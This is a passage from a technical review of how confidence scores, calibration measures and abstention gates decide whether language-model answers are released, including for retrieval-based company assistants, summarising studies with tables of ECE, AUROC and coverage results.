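A value over 100% means that, on the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half of its predictions even if they were always right. Caution did not vary consistently with model size, since the larger Qwen model was more cautious than the smaller one, while the larger GPT-5 model was less cautious than the smaller one. The prompt did not mention costs, so none of these thresholds is wrong in itself. But a company that switched from GPT-5-nano to GPT-5-mini would get a very different escalation policy without changing any settings.

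DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju next told two of the models that a wrong decision costs four times as much as an escalation. Under the cost rule, a model should then act only if it is at least 75% likely to be right. The table shows how often each model's choice matched this rule.

| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No costs stated | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning, no costs stated | 61.9% | 73.2% |
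| More reasoning, costs stated | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Qwen made little use of the costs unless it could reason at length first. Even GPT-5-mini got about one choice in eight wrong under the best conditions, although the prompt stated both the accuracy and the cost ratio.

Fine-tuning removed nearly all of these errors. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples that read the accuracy from the hint, multiplied the error rate by the cost ratio and escalated if the result exceeded 1. The trained model chose correctly in 98% to 100% of cases, including on a film-preference task it had not been trained on. Without the hint, it produced a made-up accuracy figure, typically between 75% and 85%, and used that in the calculation. It still chose correctly about 84% of the time across six cost ratios, mainly because any figure in that range gives the right choice when the ratio is extreme. At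 a ratio of 4, it was right only 48% to 68% of the time. The model had learned to apply the cost rule, which a line of code could do, but not to estimate its own accuracy.

### The hidden threshold

Critics object that a model that decides for itself when to decline still has a threshold, which the deployer cannot see or set. Stating a threshold in the prompt does not solve this. When Kumaran and colleagues told GPT-4o to answer only if its confidence exceeded a given percentage, it declined more often as the percentage rose. But when its confidence was 80%, it should have answered at any threshold below 80%, and it declined half the time at a threshold of about 46%.

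The hidden threshold also changes with the prompt's wording. The prompt that worked for GPT-4o produced almost no abstentions in Gemma until the stated threshold reached 80%, so the researchers generated 20 paraphrases and used the one that worked best. In the *I-CALM* tests, when models were allowed to say "I don't know", coverage was 70.4% for Gemini, 29.0% for GPT-5 mini and 0.2% for Llama. Multiplying all the payoffs by 10, 100 or 1,000 should not change coverage, because the break-even confidence stays at 0.70. But GPT-5 mini's coverage ranged from 50.9% to 58.3%, a wider spread than when the break-even confidence went from 0.60 to 0.90. Wording can also shift the scores used by an outside gate, but the deployer can measure that shift and adjust the threshold.

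Defenders reply that the model can use information that a single score leaves out. Kumaran and colleagues offer some support for this. In all four models they analysed, stated confidence and token-based confidence each helped to predict abstention after accounting for the other. The two scores were only weakly correlated, at about 0.3 to 0.4. However, stated confidence was worse than token-based confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones, so using it as well does not necessarily improve the decision. Better evidence comes from Llama on PopQA, where the payoff prompt had a lower released error rate than a threshold on either stated confidence or token probability.

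The results for GPT-5 mini on PopQA and Qwen3-14B on TriviaQA favour an outside threshold, as do all the attempts to adjust a model's caution by giving it numbers. Extra information can also be used outside the model's own decision. Terven and colleagues trained a scorer on the question and answer together, and its output was still a number that a deployer could compare with any threshold.

A deployer who lets the model decide can at least certify the result by testing it. The model's choices give a single point on the risk-coverage curve, so the test needs no correction for trying several thresholds. If the model fails, though, the deployer has no threshold to raise and has to rewrite the prompt or retrain the model, then test the new version on fresh questions.

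## Whether confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones

Every approach described so far depends on a measurable difference between a model's right and wrong answers. Alves and Vermeersch compared eight scores to see which ones show this difference.

In their test, the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 got 81% of 10,705 questions right. For each score, they looked for the lowest threshold at which the released answers reached a target accuracy, and recorded the coverage at that threshold. The table shows six of the eight scores. The last column gives results on six other datasets that were not used to train the scorers.

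| Score | ECE | AUROC | Coverage at 90% accuracy | Coverage at 95% accuracy | Coverage at 95%, new datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on hidden states | 0.22 | 0.88 | 85.5% | 62.1% | 20.7% |
| Text-only classifier (random forest) | 0.30 | 0.80 | 73.1% | 22.7% | 0.3% |
| Token probability | 0.11 | 0.80 | 71.8% | 15.4% | 0.3% |
| Laya, a typed decision model | 0.07 | 0.74 | 57.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
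| Judge | 0.07 | 0.72 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Stated confidence | 0.07 | 0.57 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The three scores with the lowest calibration error had the lowest coverage at the 95% target. No threshold on stated confidence produced a set of released answers that was even 90% correct.

### How a low calibration error can hide a useless gate

Like score A in the thousand-question example, stated confidence was the same for almost all the answers. A model that states 0.87 for every answer and gets 80% of them right has an ECE of 0.07, which is what Alves and Vermeersch measured for stated confidence.

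Resolution, the part of the Brier score that measures how much accuracy differs between groups of answers, was 0.012 for stated confidence and 0.064 for the probe. Perfect separation would have given about 0.16 and 0.15, so stated confidence achieved less than 10% of the possible value and the probe about 40%.

The probe's ECE was large because its scores were too low, which was a harmless error. Training had given extra weight to wrong answers, and each training question had only one accepted answer, while many test questions had several. Platt scaling reduced the ECE of the probe from 0.22 to 0.006 and that of stated confidence from 0.07 to 0.009. All eight scores then had an ECE of 0.020 or below. The coverage figures in the table stayed the same, as they do under any rescaling that keeps the order of the answers.

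AUROC is a better guide than ECE here, but scores with similar AUROCs can differ widely in coverage. Token probability and the text-only classifier had an AUROC of 0.80, not far below the probe's 0.88, yet they released only a quarter to a third as many answers at the 95% target. Meeting that target requires 19 correct answers for every released error, so a few errors with very high scores are enough to cut coverage sharply. AUROC averages over the whole ranking and gives these errors no special weight. The most extreme case is Laya, whose coverage fell from 57.3% at a 90% target to 0.2% at 95%.

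A good confidence score raises the share of wrong answers among those withheld for staff to review. With the probe at the 95% target, 43% of withheld answers were wrong, compared with 19% of all answers. With the random forest, 24% of withheld answers were wrong, so about three-quarters of the answers staff reviewed would have been correct.

Alves and Vermeersch chose these thresholds on the same answers they used to measure coverage. When they instead chose each threshold on nine tenths of the answers and tested it on the rest, the probe's coverage at the 95% accuracy target fell only from 62.1% to 61.9%. A simpler text-only classifier with a 97% target reached only 94.2% accuracy on the held-out answers, so its error rate was nearly twice the intended 3%.

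### The probe on unfamiliar questions

The six new datasets contain 8,724 questions on subjects such as biomedicine, film plots and school textbooks, each with a passage to read. Gemma answered 65% of them correctly. The probe still ranked the answers better than any other score on all six datasets, with an overall AUROC of 0.83. But at a fixed threshold of 0.5, the accuracy of the released answers fell from 95% to 88%. The same threshold released 94% of the correct answers to questions about a single stated fact, but only 21% of the correct answers to textbook questions.

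The 20.7% coverage in the table is a best case, because Alves and Vermeersch chose the threshold using the new answers. Some of the drop from 62.1% reflects the model's lower accuracy. Even with a perfect ranking, only about 69% of the new answers could have been released at 95% accuracy, compared with 85% of the original ones. The rest of the drop may come from weaker ranking, but the data don't show how much each contributes.

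The study offers little evidence on answers given from memory, because only 164 of the original questions, all from TruthfulQA, came without a passage. On those, the probe had an AUROC of 0.62 and the judge 0.66, with widely overlapping margins of error. A stronger judge than Gemma might do better. The researchers left out agreement among repeated samples because it takes more computation. Both work for Egen AI, a consultancy that sells AI services and funded the study.

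### Why stated confidence runs high

Gemma's uniformly high stated confidence is typical of small models. In Shen's tests, for example, the median stated confidence stayed between 0.80 and 1.00. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the cause inside two 3-billion-parameter models, one Qwen and one Llama.

Zhao and colleagues asked each model a factual question, then asked for its confidence from 0 to 99. They averaged the model's raw outputs over a set of high numbers (70 to 99) and a set of low ones (0 to 30), and used the difference to measure the model's tendency towards high confidence. They then took questions that the model had answered wrongly, replaced the wrong answer in the text with the right one, and traced which internal components changed the measure.

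A small group of components in the middle and later layers accounted for most of the bias towards high numbers. In the Qwen model, eight of the ten most influential components on one dataset were also among the top ten on the other two. Cutting the 3,000 most influential connections between components, less than 0.6% of the total, reduced the bias by 74% to 79%.

Zhao and colleagues searched for these components using only wrong answers for which the model's confidence dropped when the right answer replaced them. For other wrong answers, the replacement raised the model's confidence or barely changed it. The search therefore doesn't show that the components raise confidence regardless of whether the answer is true.

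Suppressing the ten most influential components while the model stated its confidence improved calibration on all questions, including those it had answered correctly. On PopQA, the best setting lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.492 to 0.111 for Qwen and from 0.570 to 0.018 for Llama. The ECE of a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters fell from 0.647 to 0.068.

These figures don't show that the scores became better at separating right answers from wrong ones. For Llama, the setting with the lowest ECE (0.018) had a Brier score of 0.161, while another setting had a higher ECE (0.063) but a better Brier score (0.146). Both settings had the same answers, so the better Brier score must have come from greater resolution, and the setting with the higher ECE was probably the better one for a gate.

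### When every sample makes the same mistake

Scoring confidence by agreement among repeated samples avoids the model's habits in stating numbers, but it can't separate right answers from wrong ones when the samples all agree. Suppose a system asks each of 1,000 questions ten times, and on 400 of them all ten answers have the same meaning. If 60 of those 400 answers are wrong, even the strictest gate has a 15% error rate, and labeling more answers won't certify a 10% target.

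Liu (2026) argues in *The Alignment Tax* that training models on human preferences often makes all of a model's sampled answers to a question agree. On 790 TruthfulQA questions, ten samples formed a single group for 40% of questions when Liu grouped answers by shared word pairs, and for 79% when he grouped them by similarity of meaning. On those questions, agreement has an AUROC of exactly 0.5, because every answer gets the same score. Raising the randomness of the sampling made little difference.

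To identify the cause, Liu compared Qwen3-14B before and after its instruction and preference training. The share of questions with a single group rose from 1.0% to 28.5%. In another model with published intermediate versions, the share was 0.0% at first, 1.5% after training on example answers and 4.0% after direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

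The effect is consistent in direction but varies greatly in size. The share of affected questions was 5.5% for Llama 3.2 3B, 1.0% for Mistral 7B and 0.5% for Tulu 3, whose training also used preferences. The 40% figure is therefore a poor guide to other models. The work also comes from a single independent researcher. Token-level uncertainty did somewhat better than agreement on the affected questions, with an AUROC of 0.603, but was near chance on TruthfulQA as a whole, at 0.52. On grade-school mathematics its AUROC was 0.724, and answering only the half of the questions with the lowest uncertainty raised accuracy from 84.4% to 93.2%.

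Sampling can also work well on factual questions. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) tested four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Semantic entropy, the score that Dong and Shinnou used, had an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.88 on trivia questions. It beat a probe trained to predict correctness for Llama and Ministral.

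The difficulty appeared when the target error rate was low. Many of the Qwen model's answers, both right and wrong, had a semantic entropy of zero. On biomedical questions, Ministral's error rate stayed above 15% unless the gate withheld nearly all answers, and thresholds set for a lower error rate missed that target by a wide margin. The probe gave different scores to answers with the same semantic entropy, so Phillips and colleagues combined the two scores with a logistic regression. In most of their tests, this improved the ranking and brought actual error rates closer to the target. The main exception was the hardest dataset, a set of open-ended medical questions, where the probe was less reliable.

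Larger models also make consistent mistakes. In *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories*, Boubnovski Martell, Stoisser and colleagues (2026) sampled answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on three difficult tests: MedQA, the graduate-level science test GPQA, and the multi-subject test MMLU-Pro. They divided the wrong answers by whether any sample had reached the right answer. In all six combinations of model and test, agreement was usually higher when none had. A gate that relies on agreement is therefore more likely to release an error when no sample has reached the right answer.

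This comparison covers only wrong answers, so agreement can still be useful overall. Across the six combinations, agreement among eight samples separated right from wrong answers with a median AUROC of 0.71. With only four samples, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues raised the median to 0.78 by combining the model's stated confidence, how often a second model proposed the right answer, and how closely the reasoning text approached one of the candidate answers in meaning. Their method needs several extra model calls per question, as well as labelled answers to fit the combination.

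No single type of score is best for every task and model. In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) compared 46 scores on four tasks and three older open models. They found that the link between uncertainty and unsupported answers "varies widely and is often weak". The ranking of the scores also changed considerably with the task and the model, though several stayed near the bottom.

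### Scorers trained for closed models

A deployer who can't read a commercial model's internal states can still train a separate scorer on questions and the model's answers. Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026) did this in *Pinocchio*, on a larger scale and with much stronger models than Alves and Vermeersch. They fine-tuned an open Qwen model with 8 billion parameters on 32,419 graded responses from seven models to questions from 20 benchmarks, some with images. The scorer reads the question and the response once and outputs a probability that the response is correct.

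| Model that wrote the answers | Responses used in training | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Yes | 0.852 |
| GPT-5.6 | Yes | 0.852 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Yes | 0.859 |
| Kimi 3 | Yes | 0.862 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | No | 0.863 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | No | 0.783 |
| GPT-6 Astra | No | 0.804 |

None of the test questions were in the scorer's training data. Its ECE was between 0.129 and 0.141 for the first four models. Its AUROC averaged 0.814 over thirteen models that contributed no training data. The GPT-6 Astra figure is based on 380 responses.

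Hayes and colleagues compared Pinocchio with the models' stated confidence on 1,953 responses from GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5-397B. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.610 and an ECE of 0.299, which Platt scaling reduced to 0.034 without changing the AUROC. Pinocchio had an AUROC of 0.863 and an ECE of 0.107. Choosing by ECE after scaling would again have meant picking the worse score for a gate, this time with models far larger than Gemma 2.

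Only about half of these responses were correct. With Pinocchio, the gate could release between 27% and 35% of each model's answers with at most 10% errors, and between 14% and 21% with at most 5%.

Some of Pinocchio's success comes from identifying hard questions, because a scorer can raise its AUROC on the pooled benchmarks by giving low scores to everything from the hardest ones. To remove this advantage, Hayes and colleagues took 397 questions that some models had answered correctly and others wrongly, and ranked only the responses to the same question against each other. The AUROC was 0.726, so the scorer does extract information from the responses themselves, though less than the pooled AUROC suggests.

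The scorer also received the names of the benchmark and the model. Without them, its AUROC fell from 0.863 to 0.813. A help desk would have no benchmark name to supply. AUROC also varied by benchmark. It was 0.958 on LiveBench, a broad test with frequently renewed questions, 0.653 on GPQA, and 0.557 on the illustrated questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level problems.

Calibrating Pinocchio's scores for a new model requires at least some graded answers. On four open models outside the training data, its average ECE was 0.259, and Platt scaling on 100 graded answers lowered it to 0.076. Typed decision models can't simply replace Pinocchio. TypeSafe AI's Jev ranked its own decisions well in the tests described earlier, but it was less accurate at ranking other models' text answers. When Hayes and colleagues tested it on that task, its AUROC was 0.666, compared with 0.868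 for Pinocchio on the same answers.

### The legal test of GPT-5.5

Saka (2026), in *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction*, gave two strong models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, the facts of 200 cases from the European Court of Human Rights and asked for the probability that the court had found a violation. The court had found one in half of the cases. The AUROC was 0.851 for GPT-5.5 and 0.830 for Claude, far above most results for stated confidence.

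This AUROC, however, is the chance that a case with a violation receives a higher probability than a case without one. A gate needs to know whether the model's correct predictions are more confident than its wrong ones, and the two can differ completely. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.9 whenever it predicts a violation and 0.1 whenever it doesn't, and is right in 85% of cases of each kind. For a random pair of one case with a violation and one without,

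$$\text{AUROC} = 0.85^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(2 \times 0.85 \times 0.15) = 0.85.$$

That nearly matches GPT-5.5's result. But the model is 90% confident in every prediction, so its confidence has an AUROC of 0.5 for separating right predictions from wrong ones. GPT-5.5's probabilities were presumably more varied, since the prompt asked for the full range, but the reported AUROC isn't enough to tell how well they would work in a gate.

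The models also had little advantage over a classifier based on word frequencies, which had an AUROC of 0.837. Both models were poorly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.205 for GPT-5.5 and 0.158 for Claude. Calibration became much worse when Saka, who works for the legal AI company JudicialMind, combined the models' paragraph scores using formulas that assumed violations in 89.8% of cases, the rate in the training data. Only half of the test cases had violations, so the ECE rose to about 0.46 for both models. Taking a simple average of the same scores did not have this effect.

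### How far the small-model results carry over

More direct evidence on stronger models comes from studies that compare stated confidence with the correctness of the answer.

| Model | Questions | AUROC of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Reading passages | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | GPQA, MedQA, MMLU-Pro | 0.53 to 0.58 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 benchmarks | 0.57 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20 benchmarks | 0.64 |
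| GPT-5-mini | 20 benchmarks | 0.65 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPQA, MedQA, MMLU-Pro | 0.57 to 0.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPQA, MedQA, MMLU-Pro | 0.65 to 0.76 |

The questions and methods differ, so small gaps between rows mean little. The figures for Llama, Gemini and Claude are also somewhat high, because Boubnovski Martell and colleagues asked for confidence in five separate attempts and fitted a regression to the results. Size alone doesn't ensure better separation, since a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters did no better than Gemma with 2 billion. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did much better, especially on the medical questions, where its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.76. That is still below the 0.80 that token probability reached in Alves and Vermeersch's test, where a threshold on it could release only 15.4% of the answers at a 95% target.

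Hayes and colleagues didn't repeat their test of stated confidence on Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra, so their results for these models show how well an outside scorer works but not how well the models' own scores do. The causes are even less certain, because Zhao and colleagues examined models with at most 7 billion parameters, and the effect of preference training varied widely even among the small models that Liu tested. Of the three explanations, consistent errors have the most support for larger models, because they also distorted agreement scores for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

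Coverage figures carry over to other questions least well, because they depend on how often the model is right. A model that gets 96% of a company's routine questions right can answer all of them and still meet a 95% accuracy target. Researchers who test strong models avoid such questions because the models make too few errors on them to study, and Hayes and colleagues preferred benchmarks on which strong models score between 20% and 80%. Of these, Pinocchio was worst at ranking right answers above wrong ones on the easier benchmarks, where the models were right at least 65% of the time. Its AUROC there was 0.724, compared with 0.909 on benchmarks of medium difficulty and 0.840 on the hardest. Most companies would deploy an assistant only where it is usually right, so the easier benchmarks are probably the closest match to their own questions.

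## Confidence and evidence in retrieval-based answering

A company's assistant usually answers from documents that a search step has fetched, as the electronics retailer's assistant did when asked about opened headphones. Good documents make correct answers more common, but whether they also make the confidence score more trustworthy depends on what the search returns.

If the documents contain the answer, the score should be high when the draft repeats it correctly and low when the model has misread it. If they don't, the score should equal the chance that the model is right from memory. That chance may be high for a general-knowledge question, but it is close to zero for a question about one retailer's returns policy.

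If the documents give conflicting answers, at most one of those answers is right. When there are two and nothing favours either, neither should get a confidence score above 0.5. A later date or a more authoritative source can justify a higher score for one of them.

Out-of-date documents are harder to handle because an obsolete page still reads like a clear answer. The confidence score has to depend on something besides the wording, such as the page's date. If one in ten of a company's help pages is obsolete and the obsolete ones aren't marked, even a model that reads a random page perfectly will be right only 90% of the time.

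### With and without a supporting passage

In *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested the first two cases on simple factual questions that a single passage could answer. They gave English questions to a Llama model and Chinese ones to a Qwen model, both with roughly 7 billion parameters. Some passages supported the right answer, while others resembled the question in wording or meaning but did not answer it. The table shows Brier scores (lower is better) for agreement among 16 samples and for one form of stated confidence, excluding questions the model declined.

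| Passages | Agreement, English | Agreement, Chinese | Stated, English | Stated, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.127 | 0.250 | 0.445 | 0.477 |
| 10 unhelpful | 0.192 | 0.261 | 0.139 | 0.441 |
| 1 supporting, 9 unhelpful | 0.026 | 0.078 | 0.208 | 0.119 |
| 5 supporting, 5 unhelpful | 0.010 | 0.150 | 0.023 | 0.242 |
| 1 supporting, 19 unhelpful | 0.028 | 0.075 | 0.042 | 0.124 |

One supporting passage made a large difference to both scores. Adding four more helped in English but hurt in Chinese. When every passage was unhelpful, agreement did worse than with no documents, while stated confidence did better, especially in English.

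Much of the improvement comes from better answers, since the Brier score also falls when a model is right more often. Qwen2.5-7B got 41.1% of its answers right without documents and 86.3% with one supporting passage among ten, and its overall Brier score fell from 0.245 to 0.079. A constant score equal to the model's accuracy, like score A in the thousand-question example, would have had a Brier score of about 0.242 without documents and 0.118 with them, so roughly three quarters of the improvement reflects higher accuracy. Without documents, Qwen's score was no more informative than a constant.

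Unhelpful passages also made Qwen decline questions it could have answered. With ten such passages, it declined 36.3% of all questions, compared with 2.7% without any passages. Among the questions it could usually answer from memory, the share it declined rose from zero to 35.5%.

With an ordinary confidence threshold, the model declined even more of the answerable questions, 77.0%. Zhou and colleagues therefore built a gate with two stages. It first compares the model's uncertainty with and without the documents to judge whether the model can answer from memory. It applies the usual threshold only if neither memory nor the documents seem to supply an answer. With this gate, the model declined 28.2% of answerable questions, and the share of outputs that were either correct answers or justified refusals rose from 43.7% to 52.3%. Every passage in this test was unhelpful, so the results are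 weak evidence of how the gate would perform with a search engine that usually finds the right page.

### Irrelevant and contradictory passages

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, examined the confidence stated by four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They used four benchmarks: Natural Questions; HotpotQA and Bamboogle, which require combining facts; and StrategyQA, which has yes/no questions. With three Wikipedia passages from a search engine, each model's average ECE was between 0.41 and 0.58, and its average AUROC was between 0.55 and 0.68. The comparison includes no results without documents, so it doesn't show whether retrieval improved or worsened the scores.

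A second experiment isolated the effect of bad passages. Liu and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write passages that were irrelevant, were on topic but lacked the answer, or supported a wrong answer. These are the averages for Llama 3.1 8B over the four benchmarks. The ranges cover different positions of the supporting passage.

| Passages | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| One supporting | 0.093 | 0.684 |
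| One supporting, two on the same topic | 0.139 to 0.145 | 0.574 to 0.590 |
| One supporting, two irrelevant | 0.162 to 0.164 | 0.533 to 0.564 |
| One supporting, two contradicting it | 0.445 to 0.525 | 0.431 to 0.599 |
| Only irrelevant | 0.273 | 0.738 |
| Only on the same topic | 0.258 | 0.690 |
| Only supporting wrong answers | 0.777 | 0.416 |

Confidence scores were least reliable when the retrieved passages contradicted each other. The models tended to pick one answer and give about the same confidence as when they had only the passage supporting it, whereas a sound score would have fallen sharply.

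When the passages merely lacked the answer, Llama was overconfident, but its confidence still ranked right answers above wrong ones at least as well as when it had the supporting passage alone. A deployer could correct for the overconfidence by moving the threshold. When Llama had only false passages, its wrong answers tended to get higher confidence than its right ones, so a stricter threshold would generally make the released answers less accurate.

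Neither study tested out-of-date documents. The last row is the closest substitute, since an obsolete page also supports a wrong answer that nothing else in the retrieved text contradicts. Real obsolete pages may be even harder to catch, because the model may have learned the same outdated fact in training, leaving no conflict between its memory and the document.

### Training models to discount bad passages

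NOVA is also the name of Liu and colleagues' remedy. It trains models to follow three rules. Let $f(q, P)$ be the answer and confidence that a model gives for question $q$ with passages $P$:

1. If passages contradict one another, the result should match the one without documents: $f(q,P) \approx f(q,\varnothing)$.
2. If some passages are irrelevant, removing them should change nothing: $f(q,P) \approx f(q,P \setminus P_{\text{irrelevant}})$.
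3. If no passage helps to answer the question, the result should again match $f(q,\varnothing)$.

To make training examples, the researchers sampled 16 responses to each of several thousand HotpotQA questions. They kept the responses in which the model judged every passage correctly and applied the rules, then chose the one with the lowest Brier score for each question. They then balanced the types of evidence and used the remaining 1,945 examples for fine-tuning.

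Averaged over the four models and four benchmarks, ECE fell from 0.405 to 0.296 and AUROC rose from 0.66 to 0.73. Putting the rules in the prompt without training gave about half of the ECE improvement but lowered the average AUROC to 0.64. A deployer who only edits the prompt may therefore improve calibration but make a confidence threshold worse at separating correct answers from incorrect ones.

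ECE also fell by 8.0 points in what the paper calls an out-of-distribution test, which used two of the same benchmarks with five passages instead of three. More convincingly, it fell by 19.1 points with passages from Contriever, a real search model. Accuracy rose slightly for three models and dropped by about 5 points for Llama. Average ECE was still near 0.3 after training, which is much too high to take a threshold of 0.90 literally.

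The first and third rules suit general knowledge better than company documents. If two of the retailer's pages give different return policies, the model can't resolve the conflict using what it learned in training about other shops' policies, so the assistant should pass the question to an employee.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CalibraRL*, train the model to decline by itself when it can't answer reliably from five retrieved passages. The reward for an answer depends on its average token probability $c$:

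$$R_{\text{answer}} = \begin{cases} 1 - \tfrac12(1-c)^2 & \text{if correct},\\ -1 - \tfrac12 c^2 & \text{if wrong.}\end{cases}$$

The reward for declining depends on the model's other attempts at the same question. If $C$ of them were correct and $W$ were wrong, the method estimates the probability $u$ that the model's accuracy on this question is below one half:

$$u = \Pr\bigl(a < \tfrac12\bigr), \quad a \sim \text{Beta}(1+C,\,1+W), \qquad R_{\text{decline}} = \tfrac12(2u-1).$$

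When one of four attempts is correct, $u$ is 0.81 and declining brings a reward of 0.31. When three are correct, $u$ is 0.19 and declining brings a penalty of 0.31, which is meant to discourage a model from declining questions it can usually answer.

The figures below are shares of all questions, calculated from the paper's averages over three datasets. Fixed rewards are 1 for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −1 for an error, as in an earlier method called TruthRL.

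| Model and training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, correctness only | 53.8% | 46.1% | 0.1% |
| Llama 3 8B, fixed rewards | 42.2% | 20.3% | 37.5% |
| Llama 3 8B, CalibraRL with 0 for declining | 37.7% | 16.1% | 46.2% |
| Llama 3 8B, full CalibraRL | 36.0% | 14.2% | 49.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, correctness only | 55.3% | 44.7% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fixed rewards | 38.3% | 22.9% | 38.8% |
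| Qwen2.5-7B, CalibraRL with 0 for declining | 40.5% | 20.2% | 39.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, full CalibraRL | 40.0% | 19.2% | 40.8% |

CalibraRL reduced errors with both models. With Qwen it also produced more right answers than fixed rewards did, but with Llama the number of right answers fell about as much as the number of errors. The adaptive reward for declining was meant to reduce needless abstention, but both models declined more often with it than without it and gave slightly fewer right answers.

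Average ECE over both models and all three datasets fell from 0.35 to 0.24. The main comparison has no baseline that applies an outside threshold to token probability, so the results don't show whether the trained model declines more sensibly than a model with such a threshold.

### Testing the documents instead

These methods are all meant to correct a confidence score that bad documents distort. Gating on evidence uses a separate test of the documents. If a model remains confident when its documents are useless, this test can catch errors that the confidence score misses. The deployer can also use it to see why the gate withheld an answer. If evidence was missing, the system can search again, which would be pointless if the model had misread a good page.

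*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines retrieved documents as sufficient if they contain the information needed for a plausible answer to the question. Suppose someone asks which country Ali lives in. A document saying only that he lives in Paris is insufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas. If it adds that he took the train from Paris to Marseille, it becomes sufficient. Contradictory documents are insufficient unless they also give a way to tell which answer applies. A system can apply this definition to live questions because it doesn't require knowing the right answer.

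Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, given instructions and one worked example, agreed with human labels in 93.0% of 115 deliberately difficult cases. With so few cases, its true accuracy could plausibly be from 87% to 96%.

A gate that checks only whether the documents are sufficient is crude because it would withhold many correct answers. The leading models of 2024 answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly when the documents failed the sufficiency test, partly because they already knew the answer or had a good chance of guessing it. The gate would also release some wrong answers, because the models sometimes erred even with sufficient documents. For questions about a retailer's own policies, where the models' memory is little help, it would probably withhold far fewer correct answers.

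Joren and colleagues therefore used logistic regression to combine a smaller model's sufficiency label with the answering model's own estimate of being correct. Compared with a gate on the estimate alone, this raised the accuracy of released answers by more than 10 points for Gemma 2 27B at the strictest settings on HotpotQA, and by more than 5 points for Gemini 1.5 Pro near 70% coverage. Gemma was right only 18.4% of the time on Musique, a harder set of multi-step questions. The regression's weight on sufficiency was zero for Gemma on that set, so the two gates were identical.

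A classifier trained on a model's hidden states can make a similar judgement without another model call. In *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained such classifiers for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B to predict whether a passage answers a question. The hard cases are near misses, such as a passage about the Eastern Bloc paired with a question about the Western Bloc. On new articles from SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension dataset, the classifiers had AUROCs of 0.947 and 0.934. When the unanswerable training examples had blank passages instead, the AUROCs fell to 0.923 and 0.904, even though both versions were calibrated on the same examples. It is therefore better to train an evidence test on passages that look relevant but don't answer the question.

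Better prediction had mixed effects on the answers released. When the classifiers decided which of the models' draft answers to release, word overlap with the reference answers was 3.99 points higher for Qwen and 1.93 points higher for Gemma with the classifiers trained on near misses. These classifiers released more correct answers, but also more answers to questions that the passage didn't answer. For Qwen, the gain over using no gate was inconclusive.

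### Questions that have no answer

Some questions have no answer in any document. For example, a customer might ask how to renew a free repair plan that the retailer has never offered. Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, argues that a gate needs one score for whether the answer is correct and another for whether the question is answerable. The tests used five open models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, without retrieved documents.

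Classifiers trained on the models' answer confidence could barely distinguish questions that rested on a false assumption from those that didn't, with AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.58 on 1,000 questions from a Reddit forum, split evenly between the two kinds. Classifiers trained on hidden states reached 0.69 to 0.73. An earlier test on another dataset gave 0.97 to 0.99, but a classifier given only the words of those questions reached 0.87, so differences in vocabulary accounted for much of that success.

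Telling Llama 3.1 8B to look for false assumptions did not solve the problem. It then objected to 74% of the false premises, but also to 57% of the sound questions. When the hidden-state classifier chose which questions got this instruction, the model objected to 42% of the false premises and 14% of the sound questions.

Wagner also built a gate that releases an answer only if both scores pass their own thresholds. The targets were to answer at most 15% of unanswerable questions and to release at most half of the wrong answers to answerable questions. With Llama, this gate met both targets and released 12 of the 16 correct answers (75%), compared with 5 (31%) for a single threshold on confidence. A score that merged both signals released 13, but one can't tell from it which kind of error a gate is failing to control. The gate with two thresholds failed certification for three of the five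 models, despite the lenient targets.

### Whether the draft matches its sources

A support test compares the draft with the documents. Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), sells one as part of its Bedrock service. According to AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses*, the test uses a reference source and the user's question to check a model's response in summarising, paraphrasing and question-answering tasks.

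The test gives each response one score for grounding, meaning agreement with the source, and another for relevance to the question. AWS's *GuardrailContextualGroundingFilter* describes a separate threshold for each score, and deployers can choose to block a response that fails or only record the result. Only recording the result lets them try out a threshold before it affects customers.

AWS's *Use Guardrails to prevent hallucinations in generative AI applications* explains that setting the grounding and relevance thresholds to 0.6 blocks every response that scores below 0.6 on either measure. The article recommends higher thresholds where errors matter more, as in finance, and warns that they block more responses. Its demonstration uses 0.85 for grounding and 0.5 for relevance.

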